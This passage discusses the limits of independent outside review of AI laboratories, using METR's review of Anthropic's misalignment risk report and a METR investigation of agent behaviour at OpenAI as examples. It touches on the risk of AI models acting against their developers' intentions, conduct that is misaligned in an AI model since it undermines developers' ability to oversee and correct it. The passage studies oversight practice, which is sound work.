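Outside reviewers can be somewhat independent, but they rely on the laboratory for access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. Reviewers in this position can test a company's reasoning, but they are unlikely to find evidence that the company overlooked.

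At OpenAI, METR saw the raw records, but the company set the dates the investigation covered and could remove private information from the report. The investigators acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. The agreed questions also did not cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. A laboratory would want to know both before deciding how much of the same model's other work to recheck.
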